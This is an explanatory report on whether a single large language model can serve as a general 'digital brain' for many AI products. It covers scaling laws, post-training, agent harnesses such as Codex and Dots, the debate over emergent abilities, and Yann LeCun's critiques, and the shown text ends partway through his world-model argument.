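# Can One Large Language Model Serve as a General Digital Brain? The Bet and Its Critics

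## How one model comes to drive many products

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text, and now often on images and sound, until it can estimate what comes next in almost any passage. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build a very large model of this kind, then train it further so that the same model can answer questions in a chatbot, repair software in a coding agent and prepare invoices in a personal assistant. The claim behind this strategy, which this report calls the one-model bet, is that a single large model, suitably adapted, can power most AI products.

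In *AI Reality Check*, a podcast episode of 26 March, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) called that engine the "digital brain", the core that every AI product needs to supply its intelligence. He says OpenAI and Anthropic are betting that they can use "a single massive large language model as the digital brain" for nearly anything people want done. The metaphor means only that many products can call on the same LLM, not that an LLM resembles a brain.

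Newport doubts the bet will succeed, though he admits he does not know. His episode is about Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for early work on neural networks and has long held that LLMs are a dead end. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than a billion dollars to build AI from separately trained parts instead. Much of the disagreement stems from how an LLM acquires its abilities.

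### Predicting the next token

An LLM takes in and produces text as tokens, units about as long as a short word or a piece of a longer one. In Newport's example, the input is "the cat sat". Software splits it into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The numbers pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the result. The last layer's output is used to give a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. With invented figures, "on" might get 62 per cent, "down" 15 per cent and "by" 2 per cent. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the input, and repeats the calculation on "the cat sat on". A long answer takes thousands of these repetitions, which stop when the software picks the token that marks the end.

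Pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, runs the same calculation on existing text, so the correct next token is always known. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. The loss is 0.48 if the original sentence continued with "on" and 3.91 if it continued with "by". After each batch of text, an algorithm slightly changes the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers also called weights, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Nobody has to label the text by hand, so web pages, books, computer code and transcripts of conversation can all go into the same training run.

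Nobody enters facts into the network directly. It predicts the next words of "The capital of Kazakhstan is" better if its weights carry the association, and over trillions of tokens the same pressure applies to grammar, chemistry and chess openings. The network therefore acquires implicit knowledge as a by-product of prediction, spread over the weights in a form that nobody can read or edit. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), describes this as compression. According to the survey, compression offers speed and flexibility, since the model can recombine what it holds without consulting a database. But the knowledge is also lossy, fixed when training ends, and hard to audit or update precisely. For example, Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed the name back in 2022. A clerk could update a database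 by changing one entry, but an LLM has no such entry, and its training text contains years of documents with each name.

Prediction also let one network do many jobs. Zhang and colleagues trace this through OpenAI's early models. GPT-1, in 2018, needed further training for each task. GPT-2, a year later, could attempt several tasks from a request in plain language. With GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, a user could put a few worked examples into the prompt and the model would handle a new case the same way, with no change to its weights. Translating, summarising and programming were now all done by continuing a text, and users chose between them through the prompt. Without this flexibility, a company would need a new network, or at least a new training run, for every product.

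### What size and data buy

The loss falls as the network and the training text grow, and it falls regularly enough that researchers can fit a curve to it. They call such a curve a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the version that later work usually starts from:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here L is the loss at the end of pre-training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large the network and its training data, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor could not know whether the cat sat on a mat or a chair. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by the finite data. The constants A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents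 a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to more than 400 training runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists A as about 406.4, B as about 410.7, a as 0.34 and b as 0.28.

Chinchilla, the model from the 2022 work, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. That gives a network penalty of 0.083 and a data penalty of 0.163, so its error should be about 0.25 above the floor. Making both the network and the text ten times larger lowers the penalties to 0.038 and 0.086, or about 0.12 in all. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so halving the remaining error takes a hundred times the computation. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, because scaling up always reduces the error but each further step takes much more computation than the last.

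Developers could use the formula to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Gopher, for instance, had 280 billion parameters, but the formula gave a best size of about 40 billion for the same amount of computation. The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 tokens of text per parameter, although developers often use far more because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

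The curve is weaker as a forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the 2022 method, fitted to smaller runs, could predict the loss of larger ones. The method did poorly, and it did worse as the gap in computation widened. Even a better fit would predict only loss, without showing how much a slightly lower loss changes a model's ability to, say, prove a theorem or keep accounts.

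### From text predictor to assistant

A model that has only been pre-trained is awkward to use because it may follow a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training, which covers all the later training, turns it into an assistant or an agent. Recipes differ between companies and the stages overlap, but post-training usually begins with example answers. People or other models write requests with good replies, and the model trains on these by the same next-token method as before. This teaches it the form of a helpful answer.

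The next stage of training uses human preferences. For many requests nobody can write down a single right reply, but people can readily say which of two replies they like better. Developers collect many such comparisons and often train a second network to predict them, which gives a score for any new reply. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the model produces replies and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The weakness is that the score tracks what people like, which can include wrong answers.

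Reinforcement learning doesn't need raters when a computer can check the result. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, and a program finds that three of them end in the right number. The algorithm then makes the token sequences in those three more likely and the others less likely. For programming tasks, the computer checks whether the code passes its tests. This stage differs in kind from imitating text because a successful attempt is rewarded even if no person ever wrote anything like it. For agents, Zhang and colleagues describe a corresponding shift in training data, from pairs of requests and replies to records of whole tasks that show the state of the work, the action taken, and what happened next.

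Much of what this training encourages is reasoning written out before the answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This helps because each token gets one pass through the model's layers, which is a fixed amount of computation. A model asked for 17 × 24 can first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, so that both results are in its input when it adds them, instead of having to do the whole calculation in one pass. The extra tokens take time and money. At the launch price of $50 per million output tokens on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost a dollar. In March, Newport called the trade-off "a bit of a wash" for ordinary users.

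### One set of weights, three products

All of these stages change the weights. The company then fixes the weights and deploys the model. After that, the differences between products come mostly from the scaffold (also called the harness), the ordinary software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and repeated turns. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and within weeks the model was in a chatbot, a coding agent and a personal assistant.

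In a chatbot like ChatGPT, the scaffold can be simple. Software combines the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and the user's latest message into one text and passes it to the model, which continues it with a reply. Nothing from the exchange stays in the model's weights, so the software sends the entire conversation again with each new message. A chatbot may also have tools such as web search, but in the basic case it produces one reply and then stops until the user writes again.

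OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle that drives its coding agent, Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt. *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (2026) gives a strict order for its contents: general rules, then descriptions of the available tools, then the developer's own instructions, some of them from files kept with the project. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is structured text requesting an action such as running the tests. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a user asks the agent to fix a bug in a program's login code. The agent might read several files, run the tests to see what fails, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style problem and run them a last time. In each round the model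 chooses the next step, while the harness executes commands, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

Memory becomes a problem in such long jobs because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The older remedy was to summarize the work so far whenever the window filled up, but each summary could lose the reason an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI enabled Codex to keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows. These notes are part of the text the model works from and do not change its weights.

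Dots, the personal assistant, adds persistence and extensive access. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that each agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps. It learns its owner's preferences from feedback. This need not involve the weights either, since a scaffold can store a preference as text and put it into later prompts. The largest difference is that a Dot can start the loop without a request. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication; his agent found the omission, drew up the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. While an agent is looking for work, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, and actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass a separate check. All this activity uses a lot of computation, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,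 gave as a reason for initially restricting Dots to the more expensive subscriptions (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December and attributed the change to gains in efficiency.

Developers can combine models and scaffolds, or harnesses, in different ways. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out that the Codex harness can run with other models, and the software company Cognition put GPT-6 Astra into the harness of its coding agent, Devin, on the day of the launch. This flexibility makes products quick to build but hard to judge, because a test score measures the model and scaffold together. OpenAI warns that its published results may differ somewhat from what ChatGPT users see, since the instructions and tools are different.

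The one-model bet doesn't require every product to run on exactly the same model. According to an OpenAI footnote, the version of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differed slightly from the version in Codex. OpenAI also sells more than one size of model. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) offers Astra for the hardest projects and the more economical Sol for everyday work, both across ChatGPT Work, Codex and the service for outside developers. Anthropic comes closer to a literal single model in one respect. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and only approved organisations get the less restricted Mythos. These differences matter little to the bet, which excludes training a separate brain from scratch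 for each line of work.

OpenAI seems confident on that point. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a first-hand review, Voorhees (2026) noted that each user could have only one Dot, and said OpenAI would probably argue that Astra is a strong enough generalist to make specialised agents unnecessary. He was not quite persuaded, because he wanted several Dots to keep his projects apart and suspected that the limit had more to do with a shortage of server capacity than with any principle. But his complaint concerns the scaffold, since several Dots, each with its own project and files, could all run on the same weights.

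### Three meanings of "dead end"

Critics of the bet often call it a dead end, a phrase that covers at least three claims. The first, made by LeCun, is that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they grow. Brown University (2026) quotes him objecting that an industry backed by hundreds of billions of dollars is counting on them to do so. He thinks they lack a model of the world that predicts the consequences of an action and so allows planning. His claim is compatible with LLMs being very useful without reaching human-level intelligence.

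A second claim, made by Newport, is that the single large model is "super inefficient" for most of the fields in which people want to use it. He expects smaller systems, each trained for one field, to do the same work with far less computation. A test of this claim would compare the total computation used by two systems that do the same job equally well. The result would not depend on whether either system could ever match a human in every field.

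The third claim is that the core model has already stopped getting better. Newport, speaking for what he calls a simulated LeCun, says that the fundamental improvements ended a couple of years ago and that what has looked like progress since then came from post-training and cleverer scaffolds. He is not quite consistent, since he later says the same technology is "only advancing at a very slow rate", which is a weaker charge. Whether the claim holds also depends on what counts as the core. Newport counts post-training as tuning, but it changes the weights. If the digital brain is the set of weights that a product calls on, then a model that has learned to solve harder problems through reinforcement learning is a better brain, and only the gains from the scaffold fall outside it.

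Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Models might improve for another decade and still level off short of human ability, in which case LeCun would be right even though progress had not stalled. They might reach human ability but cost so much that smaller systems remain the better buy for most jobs. The one-model bet could also succeed commercially even if LeCun is right about the limit, because most of what people pay these products to do, such as fixing a login bug or sending a forgotten invoice, requires much less ability than that limit would allow.

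## The case for one general model

The best-known argument for general AI systems comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and predates the products that now depend on it. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) looks back over 70 years of research and concludes that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that the available computation hardly changes during one research project, so researchers get ahead by building in what people already know about the problem. But over a slightly longer period, computation becomes far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones.

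Sutton's first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with a program that combined search with learning from games against itself. In speech recognition, systems built around expert knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more calculation. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helps at first but later gets in the way.

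The essay supports the one-model bet only in part. Sutton never mentions language models in it, and the general methods he recommends can produce specialised systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero used one algorithm to master several games, but according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), tricks learned in chess would not automatically carry over to a game like Othello. Sutton also wanted agents that make discoveries as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. LLMs fit this goal badly, because their training text is largely a record of what people have found out. Sutton has since become one of their critics. LLMs fit the rest of the lesson well, since nobody builds in their knowledge by hand and their training can use enormous amounts of computation.

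### New tasks from a few examples

The evidence for a general model, as opposed to a general method, came a year later with GPT-3, which could perform a task when given worked examples in the prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 examples, whereas further training for a single task usually took thousands or more.

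"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested whether GPT-3 could recover a common word after a random symbol or space was inserted between each pair of letters. For example, the right response to "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" is "succession". GPT-3 got 8 per cent right with only an instruction in the prompt, 45 per cent with one worked example, and 67 per cent with a hundred. Such exercises are unlikely to occur in ordinary text, so much of GPT-3's success probably came from the examples.

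GPT-3 also answered 80 per cent of three-digit additions correctly. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of these problems and found only 17. The model's mistakes included failing to carry a one, which looks more like faulty calculation than faulty recall. But its accuracy fell to about 10 per cent on five-digit sums, and it could almost never reverse the letters of a word, however many examples the prompt contained.

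Brown and colleagues could not tell whether a prompt teaches the model a new task or only picks out one it learned in training. They thought the model probably learned the symbol puzzles from the prompt, but had clearly learned translation in training. The difference hardly matters for most products, since one set of weights does the job either way. It matters a great deal for tasks with no precedent in the training text, because the model could not do them if prompts only picked out tasks it had already learned.

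### From prediction to understanding

The usual explanation for why a next-token predictor would acquire abilities like these starts from the claim that predicting varied text well requires modelling what the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended this claim in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed, saying in Metacast's transcript that predicting well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of the token". In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that month, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network trained this way learns a world model, meaning an internal representation that lets a system predict how a situation will change.

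AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* illustrates the claim with a case history that the model has to continue, beginning "bat farmer presents with a cough and then". Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of coughing patients in the training text develop a fever, but 90 per cent of those who work with bats do. A model that has learned only the general association between coughs and fevers gives "fever" a probability of 0.30, for a loss of 1.20 if that is the next word. A model that has also learned the link with bats gives it 0.90, for a loss of 0.11. Because training reduces the loss, it pushes the weights towards something like a theory of the disease.

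The push is weak, however. If a word like this turns up once in ten thousand tokens, predicting it correctly lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001. This helps explain why defenders of scaling care about small reductions in loss. Once a model has learned grammar and stock phrases, much of the remaining improvement must come from predicting words that depend on facts about the world. The small gain also reflects a flaw that Brown and colleagues acknowledged in 2020, that the training objective weights every token equally, whether it is a diagnosis or a comma.

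The example also gives one answer to Patel's objection. Doctors can write case histories without a theory of the disease because they only record what happened. A model predicting those histories has to anticipate what happened. A good enough theory would let it do this better than the doctors could, so learning from human writing doesn't by itself limit the model to the writers' level.

Some critics reply that an LLM is "just" a next-token predictor. In the February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander says this confuses levels. He argues that at the level where an LLM predicts tokens, a person predicts the next piece of sensory data, and nobody takes that as proof that people don't think. This seems right, but answering a bad objection doesn't show that one LLM can serve as a general digital brain.

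A better objection is that a model can also predict well by learning a large enough collection of surface patterns. Transformer describes experiments that support both views. In 2022, researchers trained an early GPT variant on lists of Othello moves, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. Other researchers trained models on driving directions in New York City until the predictions were nearly flawless, yet the city map implied by the models' internal workings was full of nonsensical routes. So learning to predict accurately sometimes produces a sound model of the subject, but not always.

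### From breadth to ability

The argument must next show that understanding many subjects makes a model better at each one. Addition works the same way in an invoice, a physics exercise and a recipe. A network with limited parameters should need fewer of them to lower its loss if it learns addition once than if it learns it separately in each setting. If a lot of knowledge is shared across subjects in this way, training on many subjects improves a model's ability in each, and a model trained on everything could outperform a specialist trained only on its own field.

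Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, says he saw language models begin to generalise at OpenAI when their training data became broader. In a February interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he recalls that GPT-1, which trained on a narrow body of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but that GPT-2, which trained on a broad scrape of web pages, began to. Given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression on data it had never seen. But GPT-2 was also more than ten times larger than GPT-1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of breadth from that of size.

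Instruction tuning provides a cleaner measurement. In this form of post-training, developers train a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, then test it on tasks left out of the training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that instruction tuning improved performance on the unseen tasks in models of roughly 70 to 100 billion parameters but worsened it in models of 8 billion or fewer. Perhaps a small network uses up its capacity on the training tasks, while a large one has room to learn how to follow instructions in general.

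This is real transfer, and it favours large models. But another group soon obtained a similar effect in smaller models of a different design, so a model doesn't need to be very large. The tasks were also all language tasks. Learning to summarise may help a model follow an instruction to classify, but that doesn't show that training on law helps with chemistry, or that a general model ends up better than a specialist with the same budget.

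### What the builders expect

Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, wrote that scaling up prediction alone was "likely to hit limits", and suggested adding reinforcement learning, objectives learned from human judgement, and images. Developers have since added all three, so the case for the bet now depends on whether these additions scale too.

Amodei still holds a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute", which he describes as basically the same as Sutton's. On this view, clever techniques matter little compared with the amount of computation, the amount of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, and an objective that keeps working at any scale. The last two of his seven factors concern numerical stability. He reports that reinforcement learning now improves models as pre-training did, across a wide variety of tasks, with scores rising in proportion to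 the logarithm of training time. Progress is therefore predictable, but each equal gain takes longer than the last, as in pre-training. If going from one week of training to two adds five points, for instance, the next five points take two more weeks, and the five after that take another four.

Amodei concedes that it is a puzzle why models need trillions of tokens when people learn from far fewer words, but he guesses that this probably doesn't matter. A network starts from random weights, whereas evolution has already given the brain much of its structure, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and a lifetime's learning. He adds that trained models adapt quickly to new material within a long prompt. Amodei has a commercial interest in this being true, though he points out that other companies have published the same logarithmic pattern for mathematics contests.

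Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a group working on Google's Gemini models (and not the Brown of the GPT-3 work), made a similar case in a public debate with Yann LeCun at Pioneer Works' *Scientific Controversies* series in late 2025. As The Decoder reports, Brown compared training to evolution, in which the simple rule of maximising offspring produced great complexity. He argued that minimising prediction error could do the same at sufficient scale, and he saw no sign of saturation. He cited models that solve Mathematical Olympiad problems absent from their training data. The mathematics results of 2026 have made that argument much stronger. He also cited studies of the networks' internal workings suggesting that they develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

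LeCun objected that children learn about the physical world from far less experience. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *Do LLMs Understand?*, a summary of the debate, Brown replied that chess programs play many more games than any person and still become superhuman. TeamDay's *Do LLMs Understand?* adds that cats learn to walk in a week, while humans take a year. A slow learner can indeed end up more capable than a fast one. But chess programs can play so many games because each simulated game takes very little time and compute. Where experience is slow or expensive to get, as in treating patients or running a company, a system that needs a million attempts may never get them.

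### Whether new abilities arrive suddenly

Builders also expect larger models to do things that no current model can, partly because this has happened before. Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near chance as models grow and then rise steeply.

Their most telling case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was to blame, since a model that reads only from left to right can't easily look back and compare the sentences. Google's PaLM kept that design and scored above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters, so the problem was scale rather than design. This result is encouraging for the bet but also makes it hard to refute, because a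 defender can answer almost any failure by asking for a larger model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness comes from the scoring. Suppose a model with N parameters has a loss of ℓ(N) per token, and this falls smoothly as N grows. The chance of getting one token right is then e to the power of minus ℓ(N), which also changes smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, and errors are independent, then

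$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left(e^{-\ell(N)}\right)^{L}$$

The invented figures below show the effect for sums, treating each digit as one token.

| Chance each digit is right | 5-digit answers fully right | Average wrong digits out of 5 | 20-digit answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | 0.08% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | 12% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one at each step, but on the 20-digit test this steady progress looks like two failures followed by a new ability.

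Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers, the jumps became smooth curves. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Among the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92 per cent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how pooling easy and hard questions can also create a false jump when their separate curves are smoother.

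The improvement itself is still real. "With bigger models, you get better performance," Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI. Scoring also doesn't account for every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested snapshots of models, saved during training, on two broad knowledge exams, using accuracy, the probability of the right answer, and another continuous score. On all three measures, performance began to improve markedly only once the pre-training loss fell below a certain threshold. Averages across training runs can also hide jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that runs with different random starting points can split into two groups, one with the ability and one without. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that the choice of score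 explains some reported cases but not all, and that researchers still can't say which jumps reflect a real change inside the model.

The bet doesn't need the jumps to be real, and gradual progress would make it easier to plan for. For users, though, the all-or-nothing score is often the right one, since a single wrong digit makes an invoice wrong. If a job takes fifty steps and any error spoils it, an agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step completes about 60 per cent of jobs. At 99.9 per cent, it completes about 95 per cent. A modest improvement in a model could therefore make a product dependable quite abruptly, although agents that check and repair their own work can do better than these figures.

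### Work that nobody can mark

The case is weakest for work whose results are hard to check. Amodei gives a 90 per cent chance that within ten years AI will be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Some of his remaining doubt concerns tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR, or writing a novel. A computer can't grade a novel the way it can test a program, and human raters are slow and fallible. The bet therefore assumes that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Amodei says this is already happening to a substantial degree, but he offered no figures when Patel pressed him.

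Companies now build practice environments that train models to use particular programs, such as Excel or Slack. Patel also wondered why a model that learns on the fly would need this training. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to provide breadth, as the web pages used to train GPT-2 were, and that no single skill matters much. If he is right, a model trained in enough of these environments should cope with an unfamiliar program almost as well as with a familiar one.

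Transformer reported in mid-2026 that training on checkable tasks accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding, and that models still struggle in open-ended situations where no action is clearly right. Some of the approach's pioneers think it needs something more. Sutskever argued in 2023 that the existing paradigm would go "really, really far", but has since called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said the field is now back in an age of research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, but sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

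## Yann LeCun's argument that language models are a dead end

At a conference in Paris in July, LeCun called LLMs useful and good with sequences of symbols, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He also has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every field. But in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" that won't come from enlarging today's models.

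He has given four main reasons over the years. They are separate arguments, and a reply that works against one can leave another untouched.

### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun's best-known argument compares the text in an LLM's training with what a small child sees. 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) sets out the arithmetic from a recent interview. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and 20 to 30 trillion would be nearly all the text publicly available on the internet. Each token takes about three bytes to store. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about two megabytes a second to the brain. So:

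$$\text{text} = (20 \text{ to } 30)\times 10^{12} \times 3 \text{ bytes} = 60 \text{ to } 90 \text{ terabytes}$$

$$\text{sight} = 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ seconds} \times 2 \text{ megabytes} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}$$

LeCun uses the same rounded figure, 100 terabytes, for the training text and for the visual data a child takes in before starting school. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 100,000 years to get through that text. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

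The comparison used to be far more lopsided. In early 2024, in social media posts and an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the largest LLMs. Nearly every figure in the calculation has changed since then.

| | Early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of text | 10 trillion | 20 to 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 20 terabytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
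| Optic nerves, per second | 20 megabytes | 2 megabytes |
| Total sight by age four | 1,150 terabytes | 115 terabytes |
| Sight divided by text | 58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |

Growth in training sets explains only part of the change. The largest revision is to LeCun's estimate of the eye's data rate, which he cut by a factor of ten. He draws the same conclusion from a ratio of 58 as from a ratio below 2, so his argument can't depend much on the number of bytes. The kind of data matters more to him. He argues that text records a narrow and abstract part of what people know, and leaves out most of the physical experience that gives a child its intuitions about space, cause and effect.

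One reply is that bytes don't measure information. A child who looks at a bedroom wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes by LeCun's count, as much data as the text of 400 long books, and learns almost nothing from it. Each moment of vision closely resembles the one before, which is why software can shrink video to a small fraction of its raw size. LeCun has answered that this redundancy is useful, because a system that learns by prediction needs regularities to find. That's true, but the redundancy also means that a terabyte of video and a terabyte of text can teach very different amounts, and nobody has a good way to convert between the two.

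People who have been blind from birth are a harder case for him, because they miss nearly all of the 115 terabytes and still reason normally. Their example shows that the optic nerve's data rate is a poor guide to how much experience a mind needs. It doesn't show that a mind can do without physical experience, since they still have touch, hearing and a body to move around in. The comparison also leaves out whatever evolution built into the child's brain, which was Amodei's reason for not worrying about how much text LLMs need.

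The simplest reply is that developers no longer train their leading models on text alone. LeCun accepts this. He said in Seoul that current LLMs learn effectively from text, images and video but still lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). If the models lacked only sensory data, companies could fix the problem by adding more video. LeCun therefore needs another reason why a next-token predictor can't make good use of video, and his argument about continuous signals, below, is meant to provide it.

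### Errors that pile up

From 2023 LeCun also argued in lectures that any system writing one token at a time must drift into error. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, whatever happened at the other tokens. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer, about a paragraph, is right 37 per cent of the time. A 1,000-token answer, a page or two, is right 0.004 per cent of the time, or about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun said this could not be fixed without a major redesign.

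The formula follows from its assumptions, but LLMs don't satisfy them. For one, the risk of error varies between tokens. Most tokens are nearly determined by the ones before them, and only a few involve a serious choice. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens carry the 0.01 risk, the answer is right about 60 per cent of the time, as in the fifty-step job described earlier.

The more important assumption is that a mistake is permanent. Let r be the chance, at each token after a mistake, that the model notices the problem and gets back on track. The probability that the text is on track after n tokens becomes

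$$P_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

When r is zero, this reduces to LeCun's formula. When r is 0.1 and e is still 0.01, the probability settles at about 91 per cent within 100 tokens and is still there after 1,000. These figures are invented, and real mistakes vary in how hard they are to spot. But any steady rate of repair prevents the exponential collapse, which results from assuming that mistakes are never corrected.

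Models do correct their mistakes. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its R1-Zero model had begun to stop and re-examine its working during reinforcement learning, although nobody had trained it on examples of doing so. This autumn's mathematics results are much stronger evidence. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts on open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. If e is 0.01, the chance of producing a million tokens without a mistake is a decimal point followed by more than 4,000 zeros. Even a one-in-ten chance would require an error rate of about one token in 430,000. Yet 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language whose checker rejects a proof if any step is invalid. The model almost certainly made many mistakes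 and either corrected them or abandoned the attempt.

LeCun's formula still describes some situations well. An agent can't unsend an email, so the repair rate r is zero for that step, even if the model notices the mistake afterwards. The repair rate will also be low wherever a model can't easily tell that it has gone wrong. A coding agent can see from a failed test that something needs fixing, but a lawyer's assistant that misreads a client's situation on page one and reasons soundly from there gets no comparable signal.

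Errors would also accumulate in the kind of system LeCun would build instead, because a system that plans by imagining the future one step at a time feeds each prediction into the next. He says in the conversation with Manyika that detailed predictions get harder the further ahead they reach. He proposes predicting in less detail over longer periods, as people do when they plan a journey without planning each footstep. That may work, but it is a way of managing accumulated error, which every system that takes many steps has to do.

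### Acting without predicting the result

At Brown in April, LeCun complained that almost none of the agents everyone was talking about could predict the outcome of their actions. He called this "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one, as Brown University reports. What he wants is a world model in a precise sense: a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the next state. In symbols, with s for a state, a for an action and f for the world model,

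$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

The system then plans by searching. It starts from the present state, runs f forward on a possible sequence of actions, and measures how far the predicted end state is from the goal. It changes the sequence to reduce that distance, and acts only when it has found a good sequence.

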